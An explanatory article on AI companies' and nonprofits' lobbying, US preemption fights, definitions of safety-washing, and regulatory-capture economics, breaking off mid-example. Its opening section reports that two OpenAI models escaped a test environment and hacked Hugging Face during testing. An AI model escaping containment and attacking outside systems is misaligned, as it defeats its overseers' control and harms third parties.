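# Safety-washing and lobbying for weak AI regulation by companies and nonprofits

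## The companies, nonprofits and laws involved

AI companies and nonprofits help write the laws that govern AI, and some of the nonprofits depend on those companies for money or staff. Critics accuse several of these organisations of safety-washing, which means presenting a company, product or piece of research as doing more for AI safety than it does.

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shows how hard that accusation is to settle. In 2025 it opposed SB 53, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. In August 2026 it asked California to make the same law stronger. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, traced the request to an accident in July, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could have learned from the accident, or it could be repairing its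 reputation, and its change of position isn't enough to tell which. It helps to know who was speaking, through what kind of organisation, and how binding the rule would be.

### Lobbying and the organisations that do it

Lobbying is the attempt to influence what legislators or officials decide. The US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 defines a "lobbying contact" as a spoken or written communication to a covered federal official, on behalf of a client or employer, about matters such as a bill or a regulation. A person counts as a lobbyist if they make more than one such contact for a client and spend at least a fifth of their time for that client on lobbying. Above a modest spending threshold, the employer or lobbying firm must register and report every quarter how much it spent and on which bills. It doesn't have to report which side it took, so a filing can show that a company lobbied on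 an AI bill without showing whether the company wanted to strengthen, weaken or defeat it. The act doesn't cover advertising that urges people to call their representatives.

Much lobbying is routine. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the work of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. CCIA opposed a broad Connecticut AI bill at a committee hearing in March 2026 and asked the governor to veto it in May, but the governor signed it. CCIA had also published an estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist attributed to faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is mostly a forecast about adoption, and it rests on CCIA's own assumptions.

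US law sorts the organisations in this field by what they may do with money. The numbers in the table refer to sections of the tax code.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Elections | Public disclosure of donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Allowed within limits | May not support or oppose candidates | Generally none, unless it is a private foundation |
| Advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, if campaigning is not the primary activity | Usually none, though gifts for election advertising can trigger it |
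| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordination with them | Must name those who give more than $200 a year |
| Trade association, 501(c)(6) | Unlimited, if it serves the members' common business interest | Allowed, if campaigning is not the primary activity | Usually none for dues, though lobbying reports must name some members that help direct the lobbying |

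Charities can do a lot of policy work despite the legal limit on their lobbying. A charity that chooses the tax code's spending test may spend 20% of its first $500,000 of expenditure on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000, and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. With a budget of $2 million, it could spend $250,000. Much policy work does not count towards the limit. A research paper can argue for or against a bill and still qualify as education if it sets out the facts fairly and does not urge readers to contact legislators, so a think tank can shape a law for years and report almost no lobbying.

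Many groups combine these forms by running a research charity, which attracts tax-deductible gifts, alongside an advocacy nonprofit that lobbies. An advocacy nonprofit may also give to a super PAC, whose filings list the nonprofit but not its donors. Campaign-finance writers use the term "dark money group" for a group that spends on politics without disclosing its donors.

### Weak and strong rules

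Almost every company in this field says it supports some kind of regulation, so the details of a rule are more informative than a company's general support for regulation. Five features of a rule matter most.

The first question about an AI law is which developers and models it covers, and at what stage of a model's life. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. An earlier federal draft set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in yearly revenue, according to ArcaMax, a news syndicator. Narrow coverage can be justified because only a few companies train models at the frontier. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, defended the FRONTIER Act on that ground in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced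 AI* (2026). Limits on which stages a law covers are less visible. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident because the models were still in testing, even though OpenAI is plainly the sort of company that the law's sponsors had in mind.

Rules also differ in what a developer must do before release. The lightest require it to publish a safety framework, which is its own policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The strictest require it to get a licence. OpenAI itself once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, so the idea was once less unusual than it may now seem.

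AI developers can assess themselves, or private auditors or the government can assess them. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one policy blueprint, argues that because there are about five frontier laboratories, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also cautions that a requirement to pass a test before release constrains developers only as far as the agency enforcing it has the staff and tools to keep up with each new model. In the United States, that agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

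The fourth feature is the consequence of a violation, which can be a fine, an order to halt, or liability to the people harmed. Liability is the hardest of these to write well. The Institute for Security and Technology treats it as what gives the other duties consequences, as long as the law grants no blanket safe harbour. A safe harbour shields a company from liability if it meets set conditions.

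Last, a law may block stronger rules elsewhere.

An invented bill shows how the features work together. Suppose that Congress considers an "Advanced Model Disclosure Act" with the following terms.

| Feature | Terms of the invented bill | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, for models on public release | Middling: reaches the largest companies, misses models in testing or internal use |
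| Before release | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the company's own tests | Weak: no minimum standard and no approval |
| Who checks | The developer, which sends a yearly statement to a federal office | Weak |
| Penalties and liability | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, and a safe harbour for any developer that follows its own framework | Weak |
| Stronger rules | States may not regulate the same models for ten years | Weak |

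For a developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine equals about 53 minutes of sales. The safe harbour weakens the bill more than the small fine does, because it gives developers immunity for following a framework they write themselves, and a vaguer framework is easier to follow. Someone who wants strict regulation could reasonably prefer no bill to this one, but could support it as a first step if the safe harbour and the ban on state laws were removed, since it would then be a modest disclosure law.

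So the five ratings do not add up to a score. A "strong" rating means that a rule is highly binding, not that it is good. A licensing office, for example, can delay harmless products or approve every product it reviews.

### Preemption

The fifth feature, preemption, has produced more political fighting in the United States than the other four. Preemption occurs when a higher-level law cancels or bars lower-level ones. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can specify in a statute how far the override extends. A federal floor sets a minimum standard that states can exceed, while a federal ceiling prevents states from going further than the federal standard. A moratorium is the extreme case because it can bar state laws without setting a federal standard in their place.

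On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, since the order could not repeal them itself. It also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

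The industry argues for a federal ceiling on state AI rules on the grounds that complying with fifty sets of rules costs more than complying with one. OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" that could slow innovation without making anyone safer. *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter from OpenAI's chief of global affairs to California's governor, made a milder proposal than a ceiling, which was to let companies satisfy state law by following federal or international frameworks. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Those laws do burden some companies, but the count includes AI bills of every kind, and by the end of 2025 only California and New York had enacted safety laws aimed at frontier developers.

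The case against a federal ceiling depends on what Congress offers in exchange. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026, combined federal duties for large developers with a three-year preemption clause, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the clause focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it "net-negative as written" because of its effect on state laws. Both judgments can be right, since a federal duty slightly better than California's is a poor trade if it also stops California and every other state from responding to the next accident.

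The first version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 its co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, rewrote that clause to set a minimum standard that states could exceed. None of the three main federal proposals now overrides stronger state law, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls "a remarkable shift in what’s politically acceptable".

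### Who is involved

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main American ones, with the two cloud companies that finance them, are these:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has a nonprofit foundation as its controlling parent.
- Anthropic makes Claude and endorsed SB 53; Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised its leaked draft of a federal bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.
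- Google makes Gemini and opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes the Llama models and finances super PACs of its own.
- xAI makes Grok; its founder, Elon Musk, supported SB 1047.
- Microsoft and Amazon sell computing power to AI developers and hold large stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively.

Investors and company-funded groups do much of the political work:

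- Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and helps to fund the super PAC Leading the Future.
- Leading the Future campaigns for a single federal rulebook; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave it a large sum, as Kim (2026), in *주별 AI 규제 반대하던 오픈AI "캘리포니아 AI 규제법 강화"⋯입장 바꾼 이유는?*, noted.
- Public First Action is an advocacy nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, with $20 million from Anthropic.
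- CCIA and TechNet are trade associations that lobby for technology companies in Washington and the states.
- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for safety practices that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

The safety nonprofits differ a good deal in method, and in how far they trust the companies:

- The Center for AI Safety is a research charity whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047.
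- Encode is an advocacy group, founded by students, that co-sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53.
- The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.
- METR tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, often with the developers' cooperation.
- The Alliance for Secure AI praised the June 2026 federal draft for its focus on catastrophic risk and opposed its preemption clause.
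- Fathom promotes a market of independent private verifiers and praised the first FRONTIER Act for creating one, in a statement that Capitol Releases carried.

### The laws by date

Four of the measures below have completed the legislative process. The three federal measures are proposals, and only the SAFE AI Act has formal backing from both parties.

- 1 August 2024: the European Union's AI Act enters into force, with duties for developers of general-purpose models from August 2025.
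- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower law on safety and disclosure, which O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes as California's second attempt.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act, six months after the legislature passed it.
- 19 November 2026: Trahan publishes a summary of the revised FRONTIER Act, which relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards.
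- 2 December 2026: Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy release a draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies.
- 3 December 2026: Senator Adam Schiff announces the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model.

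## What safety-washing means

Supporters and opponents of the laws above both appeal to safety. Critics call a misleading appeal "safety-washing," a term adapted from "greenwashing" in environmental politics, though the meaning changed when the term was applied to AI.

### Greenwashing and ethics washing

Greenwashing means making a company or product look better for the environment than it is. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, dates the word to the 1980s, when the environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined it to describe hotels that put up signs asking guests to reuse towels for the sake of the planet. Reusing towels also cut the hotels' laundry bills, and Westerveld concluded that the real aim was often profit.

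Around 2018, critics began to complain that technology companies were publishing ethical principles while governments were considering regulation. In the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), editor Ben Green cites an analysis that found 2 prominent statements of AI principles from 2014 and 16 from 2018. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, argued that ethics had become the "easy" or "soft" alternative to government regulation, and credited the term "ethics-washing" to a talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018. Wagner's example was a conference panel where a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis.

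The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, had the job of drafting "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. By March 2019, according to Metzinger's (2019) slides, no non-negotiable red lines remained. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", but also the best in the world on the subject. On his account, then, a text can serve as washing and still be better than anything else available.

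In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) agreed that people had weaponised the word "ethics" "in support of deregulation, self-regulation or hands-off governance". But she also warned against "ethics bashing", dismissing moral philosophy as a public-relations tool because companies use it as one.

### The definitions compared

Adam Scholl applied the idea to AI safety in *Safetywashing* (2022), a short post on the forum LessWrong. The post starts with a two-acre butterfly preserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took those claims from a book hostile to Chevron, and confirmed for himself that the preserve and the advertisements exist.

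Scholl may not have been the first to use the word. One commenter remembered hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018. *Beware safety-washing* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. Its author had drafted it before noticing Scholl's post.

The table lists both alongside three definitions of ethics washing. One comes from Green's article *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), one from a talk by Metzinger that Times Higher Education reported, and one from the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York.

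| Source | Definition | Requires a bad motive? | Requires an effort to avoid regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* | "adopting the language of ethics to diminish public scrutiny and avoid regulations" that would demand real concessions | Yes | Yes |
| Metzinger | An attempt to "organise and cultivate ethical debates" in order to delay or avoid regulation | Yes | Yes |
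| Carnegie Council | "feigning ethical consideration to improve how a person or organization is perceived" | Yes | No |
| Scholl | To "misleadingly portray themselves or their projects as more alignment-friendly than they are" | No | No |
| *Beware safety-washing* | Giving people the false impression that a product or practice is safe, or that a company puts safety high on its list | Not stated | No |

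Scholl's definition refers to "alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, so it is narrower than the word "safety" suggests. *Beware safety-washing* uses a broader definition that includes claims about priorities. Under that definition, a company with a harmless product could still safety-wash by exaggerating how much safety influences its decisions.

The last column matters most for AI policy. Green and Metzinger define ethics washing as an attempt to avoid regulation. The two safety definitions don't require that aim, so a start-up that overstates its safety work to attract recruits counts as safety-washing even when no legislature is considering a bill. A claim that a company wants weak regulation therefore needs evidence beyond proof of safety-washing.

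### Four parts

What the safety definitions share comes apart into four pieces:

1. A safety claim. Someone presents a product, company or piece of research as good for safety. A job title or an advertisement can do this without any explicit statement.
2. A gap between the claim and the effect. The thing does less for safety than the audience would conclude.
3. An audience that cannot check. Elsayed points out that both greenwashing and false claims about AI exploit technical facts that outsiders find hard to verify.
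4. A benefit to the claimant, such as sales, recruits, investment or lighter rules.

Suppose a company sells schools a homework chatbot labelled "safety-tested". Its staff ran 500 prompts and checked the replies for swear words, but head teachers assume the test covered advice about self-harm. Nobody has lied, yet the example has all four parts of safety-washing: the company makes a safety claim, the test falls short of the protection schools expect, schools can't see the test, and the company wins contracts because of the label.

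Now suppose the company publishes all 500 prompts and replies, and advertises only that the chatbot swore in three of the replies. The test is as limited as before, and the company still benefits. But the claim matches the evidence and any school can check it, so this is not safety-washing.

In real cases, the gap between a safety claim and what the work does for safety tends to be hard to establish. Scholl's AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every API, the interfaces through which one program controls another, and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would gather feedback about what people prefer, which would help with alignment. The claim and the benefit are easy to see here, but Scholl was guessing about the gap. He thought the project did more harm than good, though he had talked to nobody at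 the company.

### Sincere people can do it

Scholl thought the hotel signs probably help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up sincerely care. He still treated them as greenwashing because he suspected hotels would care less about wasted water if water were cheaper. People can fool themselves in the same way about AI. One commenter under his post had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament, and admitted choosing something that "looks like contributing to AI safety" without much idea of how it would make AI safer.

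If washing doesn't require intent, an accuser doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, by Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, assesses corporate ethics offices without relying on intent. It asks whether an office has power inside the organisation, and argues that an office with power is not merely symbolic.

Sincerity also stops being a defence if a company's safety work achieves nothing. In 2019 the Technical University of Munich accepted $7.5 million from Facebook for an AI ethics centre, and Metzinger said that nobody believed in Facebook's sincerity. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied in Times Higher Education that "what counts for ethics is the outcome", whatever the company's motives. Lütge had an obvious interest in saying so, but the principle is reasonable, and it applies to sincere companies too.

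If the definition of safety-washing doesn't require intent, it can include honest mistakes. A researcher might publish a safety method in good faith and see it fail two years later. Calling that safety-washing would make the word useless, because most research on a new problem fails. A sensible definition would cover only claims that went beyond the evidence the claimant had, or could easily have got, at the time.

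### What it is not

Lying requires the speaker to believe the statement is false, but safety-washing can consist entirely of true statements. Chevron's advertisements might too, since the butterflies in them are real. Hypocrisy means professing standards and not following them. It can be open and gain the hypocrite nothing, so it may lack the third and fourth parts of safety-washing.

Ordinary marketing is also selective in its praise, but buyers expect that and can often test the claims themselves. A driver learns within a month whether a car uses as little fuel as advertised, while a customer who reads that a model is unlikely to help someone build a weapon has no similar way to check.

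"AI washing" is a different claim, though the similar names cause confusion. Elsayed defines it as exaggerating or falsely claiming AI capabilities, for instance by selling a simple rule-based program as "AI-powered". *AI-washing* (2025), a study of how consumers judge such messages, also applies the term to companies that understate or deny their use of AI. Both definitions concern how much AI a product contains. AI washing overlaps with safety-washing in one of the types Elsayed lists, "trustwashing", such as making an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.

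Regulatory capture is a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. Safety-washing is a way of communicating that may be one cause of capture, but either can happen without the other.

### How "safety" stretched

The gap between claim and effect depends on what "safe" means, and people in the field disagree about that. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word has undergone "concept creep", the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the gradual widening of ideas about harm. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children by the stronger against the weaker. It later came to cover adults at work and messages online, which Haslam calls horizontal creep because these are new kinds of cases. It also came to cover single or unintended acts, which he calls vertical creep because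 they are milder.

Fearnley and Habli start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial equipment. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In AI, the meaning of "safety" has gradually widened to cover other kinds of harm, including systemic injustice, such as biased hiring, and existential risk, such as humanity losing control of a superintelligent system. It has also widened from trauma and injury to less severe harms to emotional wellbeing.

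They don't say whether the change is good or bad overall. They warn that merging safety with other desirable properties makes it easier to misrepresent general improvements in a model as safety progress, which is how one study of AI benchmarks defines "safetywashing". But wider concepts also cover harms that engineers used to miss and push developers to spell out which harms they have dealt with.

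Companies can get credit for solving hard safety problems by working on easier ones that are also called "safety". Filtering out insults is much easier than showing that a model won't escape its operators' control, yet a company can truthfully report both as "safety work", and its audience will assume it means the kind of safety they care about. *Beware safety-washing* includes among its examples companies that talk about safety when they mean that a model is unbiased and not hateful.

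Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, has the opposite worry. He fears that the word gives "a veneer of safety" to systems that discriminate, for example in policing or insurance, because the safety debate pays little attention to harms hidden inside an opaque system. Both complaints can be right about particular companies. They also show that critics can disagree about whether the same work is real safety or safety-washing.

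Some engineers object to AI companies' whole approach to safety testing. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI laboratories are wrongly replacing traditional safety assessment with broad evaluations of what a model can do. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that the companies' safety frameworks, and the laws that build on them, mostly deliver security rather than safety. In the paper's terms, a system is safe if its risk is within what society will tolerate, and secure if it complies with a policy its owner wrote. A developer can therefore follow every rule in its own framework without showing that the risk to everyone else is acceptable. The paper acknowledges that such rules can still reduce real risk, for instance by restricting a model's access to dangerous tools.

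### OpenAI's choice of words

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tracked this vocabulary at OpenAI. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications that mention ethics. They counted key terms by year and then read the passages about ethics closely.

Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. Mentions of "safe" and its variants rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, and mentions of "risk" rose from 45 to 386, while the yearly count for "ethics" peaked at 7. The article that used the word most was a 2024 announcement of a new compliance officer, where it appeared only in the title of the officer's previous job at Uber. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", 7 used a form of "ethics" in the text. Ethics came up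 more often in research publications, in 31 of the 180 that the team reviewed. Two of the three publications that used the word most had co-authors from outside the company.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety and alignment, and that this amounts to "significant ethics washing". Their word counts support the first claim better than the second. Green defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics, which OpenAI barely used. The counts are also raw totals, so some of the rise may come from OpenAI publishing more. And a word count can't measure the gap between what a company says and what it does. The study is good evidence that "safety" became OpenAI's catch-all term, which makes washing easier but doesn't establish that it happened. The study also has no comparison company, a limit Wilfley and colleagues acknowledge by calling for studies of the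 wider industry.

### An easy accusation to make

A commenter under *Beware safety-washing* worried that the term would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety. The commenter argued that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so nobody can say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. The post's author replied that the right answers on climate and humane farming are less settled than this suggests, but agreed that the field doesn't need more bludgeons.

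The worry is justified when the accusation is based on motive. Critics could call OpenAI's talk of safety a cover both when it opposed SB 53 and when it asked for a stronger version, so the accusation doesn't help anyone judge either action.

An accusation of safety-washing is more useful when it specifies the company's claim, the effect an audience would expect from it, and the evidence that the effect is missing. The company can then respond to specifics, and it often has the data that would settle the matter. Sometimes it has a good reason to keep the data private. For example, publishing a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons could be dangerous. An independent examiner would then have to review the data instead.

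Researchers around Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had already tried to make safety claims explicit with "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires that scientists attach to a paper to explain how it reduces existential risk. Commenters on Scholl's post argued about whether the sheets help. One critic compared them to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline, and cited a forecasting paper whose sheet the critic thought made a weak case. The critic feared that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something, which would increase safety-washing.

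A defender who worked for Hendrycks answered that those researchers already make such claims to funders and on social media, where they can adjust the story to each listener. A sheet commits them to one written version, which others can criticize point by point. The defender agreed that requiring sheets at every conference would be worrying, and preferred to ask for them only with papers used to seek safety funding or presented as being about safety.

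Neither side had data. Their disagreement is essentially about whether anyone reads the answers and penalises bad ones. If nobody does, a completed sheet is another unchecked safety claim, and so are the safety frameworks that California now requires large developers to publish.

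## Why a company may want weak rules, or strict ones

Some critics say AI companies weaken safety rules to save money. Others say the leading companies want strict rules because smaller competitors couldn't afford to comply. Both groups call this "regulatory capture", and both describe a real way to profit from a law. Which accusation fits a company depends largely on what a rule would cost that company and its competitors.

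### What counts as capture

Under the earlier definition, regulatory capture occurs when industry influence causes harm to the public interest. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to lax enforcement and to agencies with too little money to do their jobs, as well as to the text of laws.

Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a resulting loss to the public. A bad AI law that legislators write without any help from companies is an ordinary policy failure. If a company persuades legislators to drop a reporting deadline that nobody could meet, it has influenced the law, but the public may be better off. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation desirable because companies know things about AI that regulators need to learn. Records of meetings and lobbying budgets can establish influence, but a charge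 of capture also needs evidence that the influence harmed the public.

People disagree about what the public needs, so it is hard to show that the public lost something. When Wei and colleagues asked policy experts what AI regulation should achieve, the answers covered 14 distinct goals, including innovation and legal certainty as well as preventing harm. A law that delays a new model by six months could look like protection to someone worried about catastrophe and like regulatory capture to someone worried about competition.

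The definition also affects how to read large counts of capture. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, AIAL, an AI accountability research group in Dublin, searched 100 articles published around four events, including the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. It found 249 cases that fit one of its 27 patterns of "corporate capture". The count is high, but AIAL picked moments when companies had the most reason to lobby. Under the two-part definition, each case would still need evidence of harm to the public to count as capture.

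### Who gains from a regulation

Accounts of regulatory capture usually start with the economist George Stigler's 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He rejected the idea that governments regulate only to correct market failures. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, although almost everyone now associates it with him.

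Stigler's reasoning depends on who finds it worthwhile to organise. Suppose a rule costs each of 300 million customers 50 cents a year and gives the resulting $150 million to five companies. No customer will spend an afternoon fighting over 50 cents, but each company gains $30 million and can easily pay for a lobbying office. Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than a large, scattered public, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center.

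The same arithmetic applies to a rule that is too weak. Five companies could save $150 million on safety testing while 300 million people each bear a slightly higher risk. So Stigler's theory gives a reason to expect companies to win, but it doesn't predict whether they will ask for more regulation or less.

The phrase "as a rule" was also too strong, and another ProMarket essay lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022), in which a regulation can protect people and still reduce competition. American drug companies must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and large firms can bear the cost far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs led many smaller banks to close. A safety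 rule that burdens small AI developers might likewise be worth having.

A company can even profit from a rule that costs it money, provided that the rule costs its competitors enough more. Economists call this "raising rivals' costs". A standard model of competition, which Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, applies to firms that build products on AI models, can show how much more is enough. With two firms, a firm's sales and profit both rise and fall with the quantity

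2 − *g* − 2*c* + *gk*

where *c* is the firm's own cost per unit, *k* is its rival's, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how similar their products are. Suppose a rule adds *x* to the firm's own cost and *y* to its rival's. The firm gains only if *gy* is greater than 2*x*. If *g* is 0.8, the rule has to raise the rival's cost by more than 2.5 times as much as the firm's own. Even for nearly identical products the ratio has to be about two, so a rule that adds the same cost to every unit sold makes both firms worse off.

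The political side of the strategy is called "bootleggers and Baptists," after an example from the American South. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays had two groups of supporters, who didn't need to meet or agree. Baptists wanted the laws on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted them because they profited when their legal competitors had to close for the day.

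The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies "bootleggers and Baptists" to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. It accepts that many advocates are sincere and that some people in the industry share their concerns. But it argues that, whatever the motives, the resulting compliance costs fall hardest on small firms and newcomers.

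R Street points to competition as the companies' motive. The technical lead has passed among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices adjusted for quality have fallen by roughly 80% since 2023. That gives companies good reason to want protection from competitors, but also to want cheap rules, since a company with shrinking margins can least afford new costs. R Street itself says some companies get involved in policymaking because they expect costlier regulation if they stay out.

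### When a large company turns against a rule

In a hypothetical market, one large developer has $10 billion in yearly sales and earns 30 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales. Five small competitors each have $100 million in yearly sales and $15 million in profit. A new law then requires every developer to publish a safety framework and pay for an outside audit. This costs each developer $20 million a year, whatever its size.

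The large developer spends $20 million on compliance, or 0.2% of its sales. Each small competitor spends 20% of its sales, goes from a $15 million profit to a $5 million loss, and closes. If the large developer gains half their customers, its sales rise by $250 million and its profit by $75 million before compliance costs. The law therefore leaves it $55 million better off, though it could still publicly describe the law as a burden.

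The result changes if the law also makes developers pay for harm their models cause, or makes them wait for approval before a release. Assume liability claims average 2% of sales, and the large developer releases one major model a year, which adds $50 million in profit for each month it is on sale.

| Rule | Yearly effect on the large developer's profit |
|---|---|
| Framework and audit for everyone | +$55 million |
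| The same, with small developers exempt | −$20 million |
| Framework and audit, plus a one-month delay | +$5 million |
| Framework and audit, plus a two-month delay | −$45 million |
| Framework and audit, plus liability | −$150 million |

A delay of about 33 days, or liability claims of a little over half a percent of sales, would wipe out the gain. Different numbers would change those thresholds but not the pattern. A fixed cost drives out only small competitors, which have few customers for the large developer to win, while the large developer's liability and lost sales grow with its own business. Exempting small developers removes the gain entirely.

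The example ignores future growth. A start-up with $100 million in sales might have $5 billion in a few years, and a far-sighted company could pay a lot to prevent that. The example also assumes that the large developer has to start spending the $20 million. If it already runs the audits, the law adds no cost. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid further spending while their competitors have to catch up.

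A single law can be weaker than the public wanted and still favour large companies. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, gives the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 as an example. After a wealthy property developer threatened to put a privacy measure to the voters, legislators hurried to pass their own law first. Industry groups tried to shape the law rather than block it, and obtained softer requirements and favourable definitions. In its assessment of the rules under the act, the state still expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the compliance costs.

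Dickinson, who opposes most technology-specific laws, treats this as a warning about AI. But he grants that the act gave users meaningful new rights and led other places to consider similar laws. The case is therefore better evidence that industry influenced the law than that the public was harmed, unless one compares the act with the stricter measure that voters never got to consider.

### Rules that fall on somebody else

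A company may also care where in the supply chain a rule applies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a game with a regulator and two kinds of company. A "generalist" makes a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The game proceeds in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the generalist, the specialist or both.
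2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The generalist builds the model to a safety level of its choice.
4. The specialist can make it safer still, and the product goes on sale.

If either company pulls out, both earn nothing. In the simplest version, only safety varies. The generalist raises it to a level *b*, and the specialist then brings it to its final level *s*. In the paper's worked example, revenue equals *s*, the generalist pays *b*², and the specialist pays (*s* − *b*)². Each further increase in safety costs a company more than the last, so a given level of safety costs least when the two share the work. We also assume that they split the revenue equally, to keep the arithmetic simple.

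With no regulation, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, bringing it to 0.5. Each company earns 0.1875, which is its revenue of 0.25 minus a cost of 0.0625.

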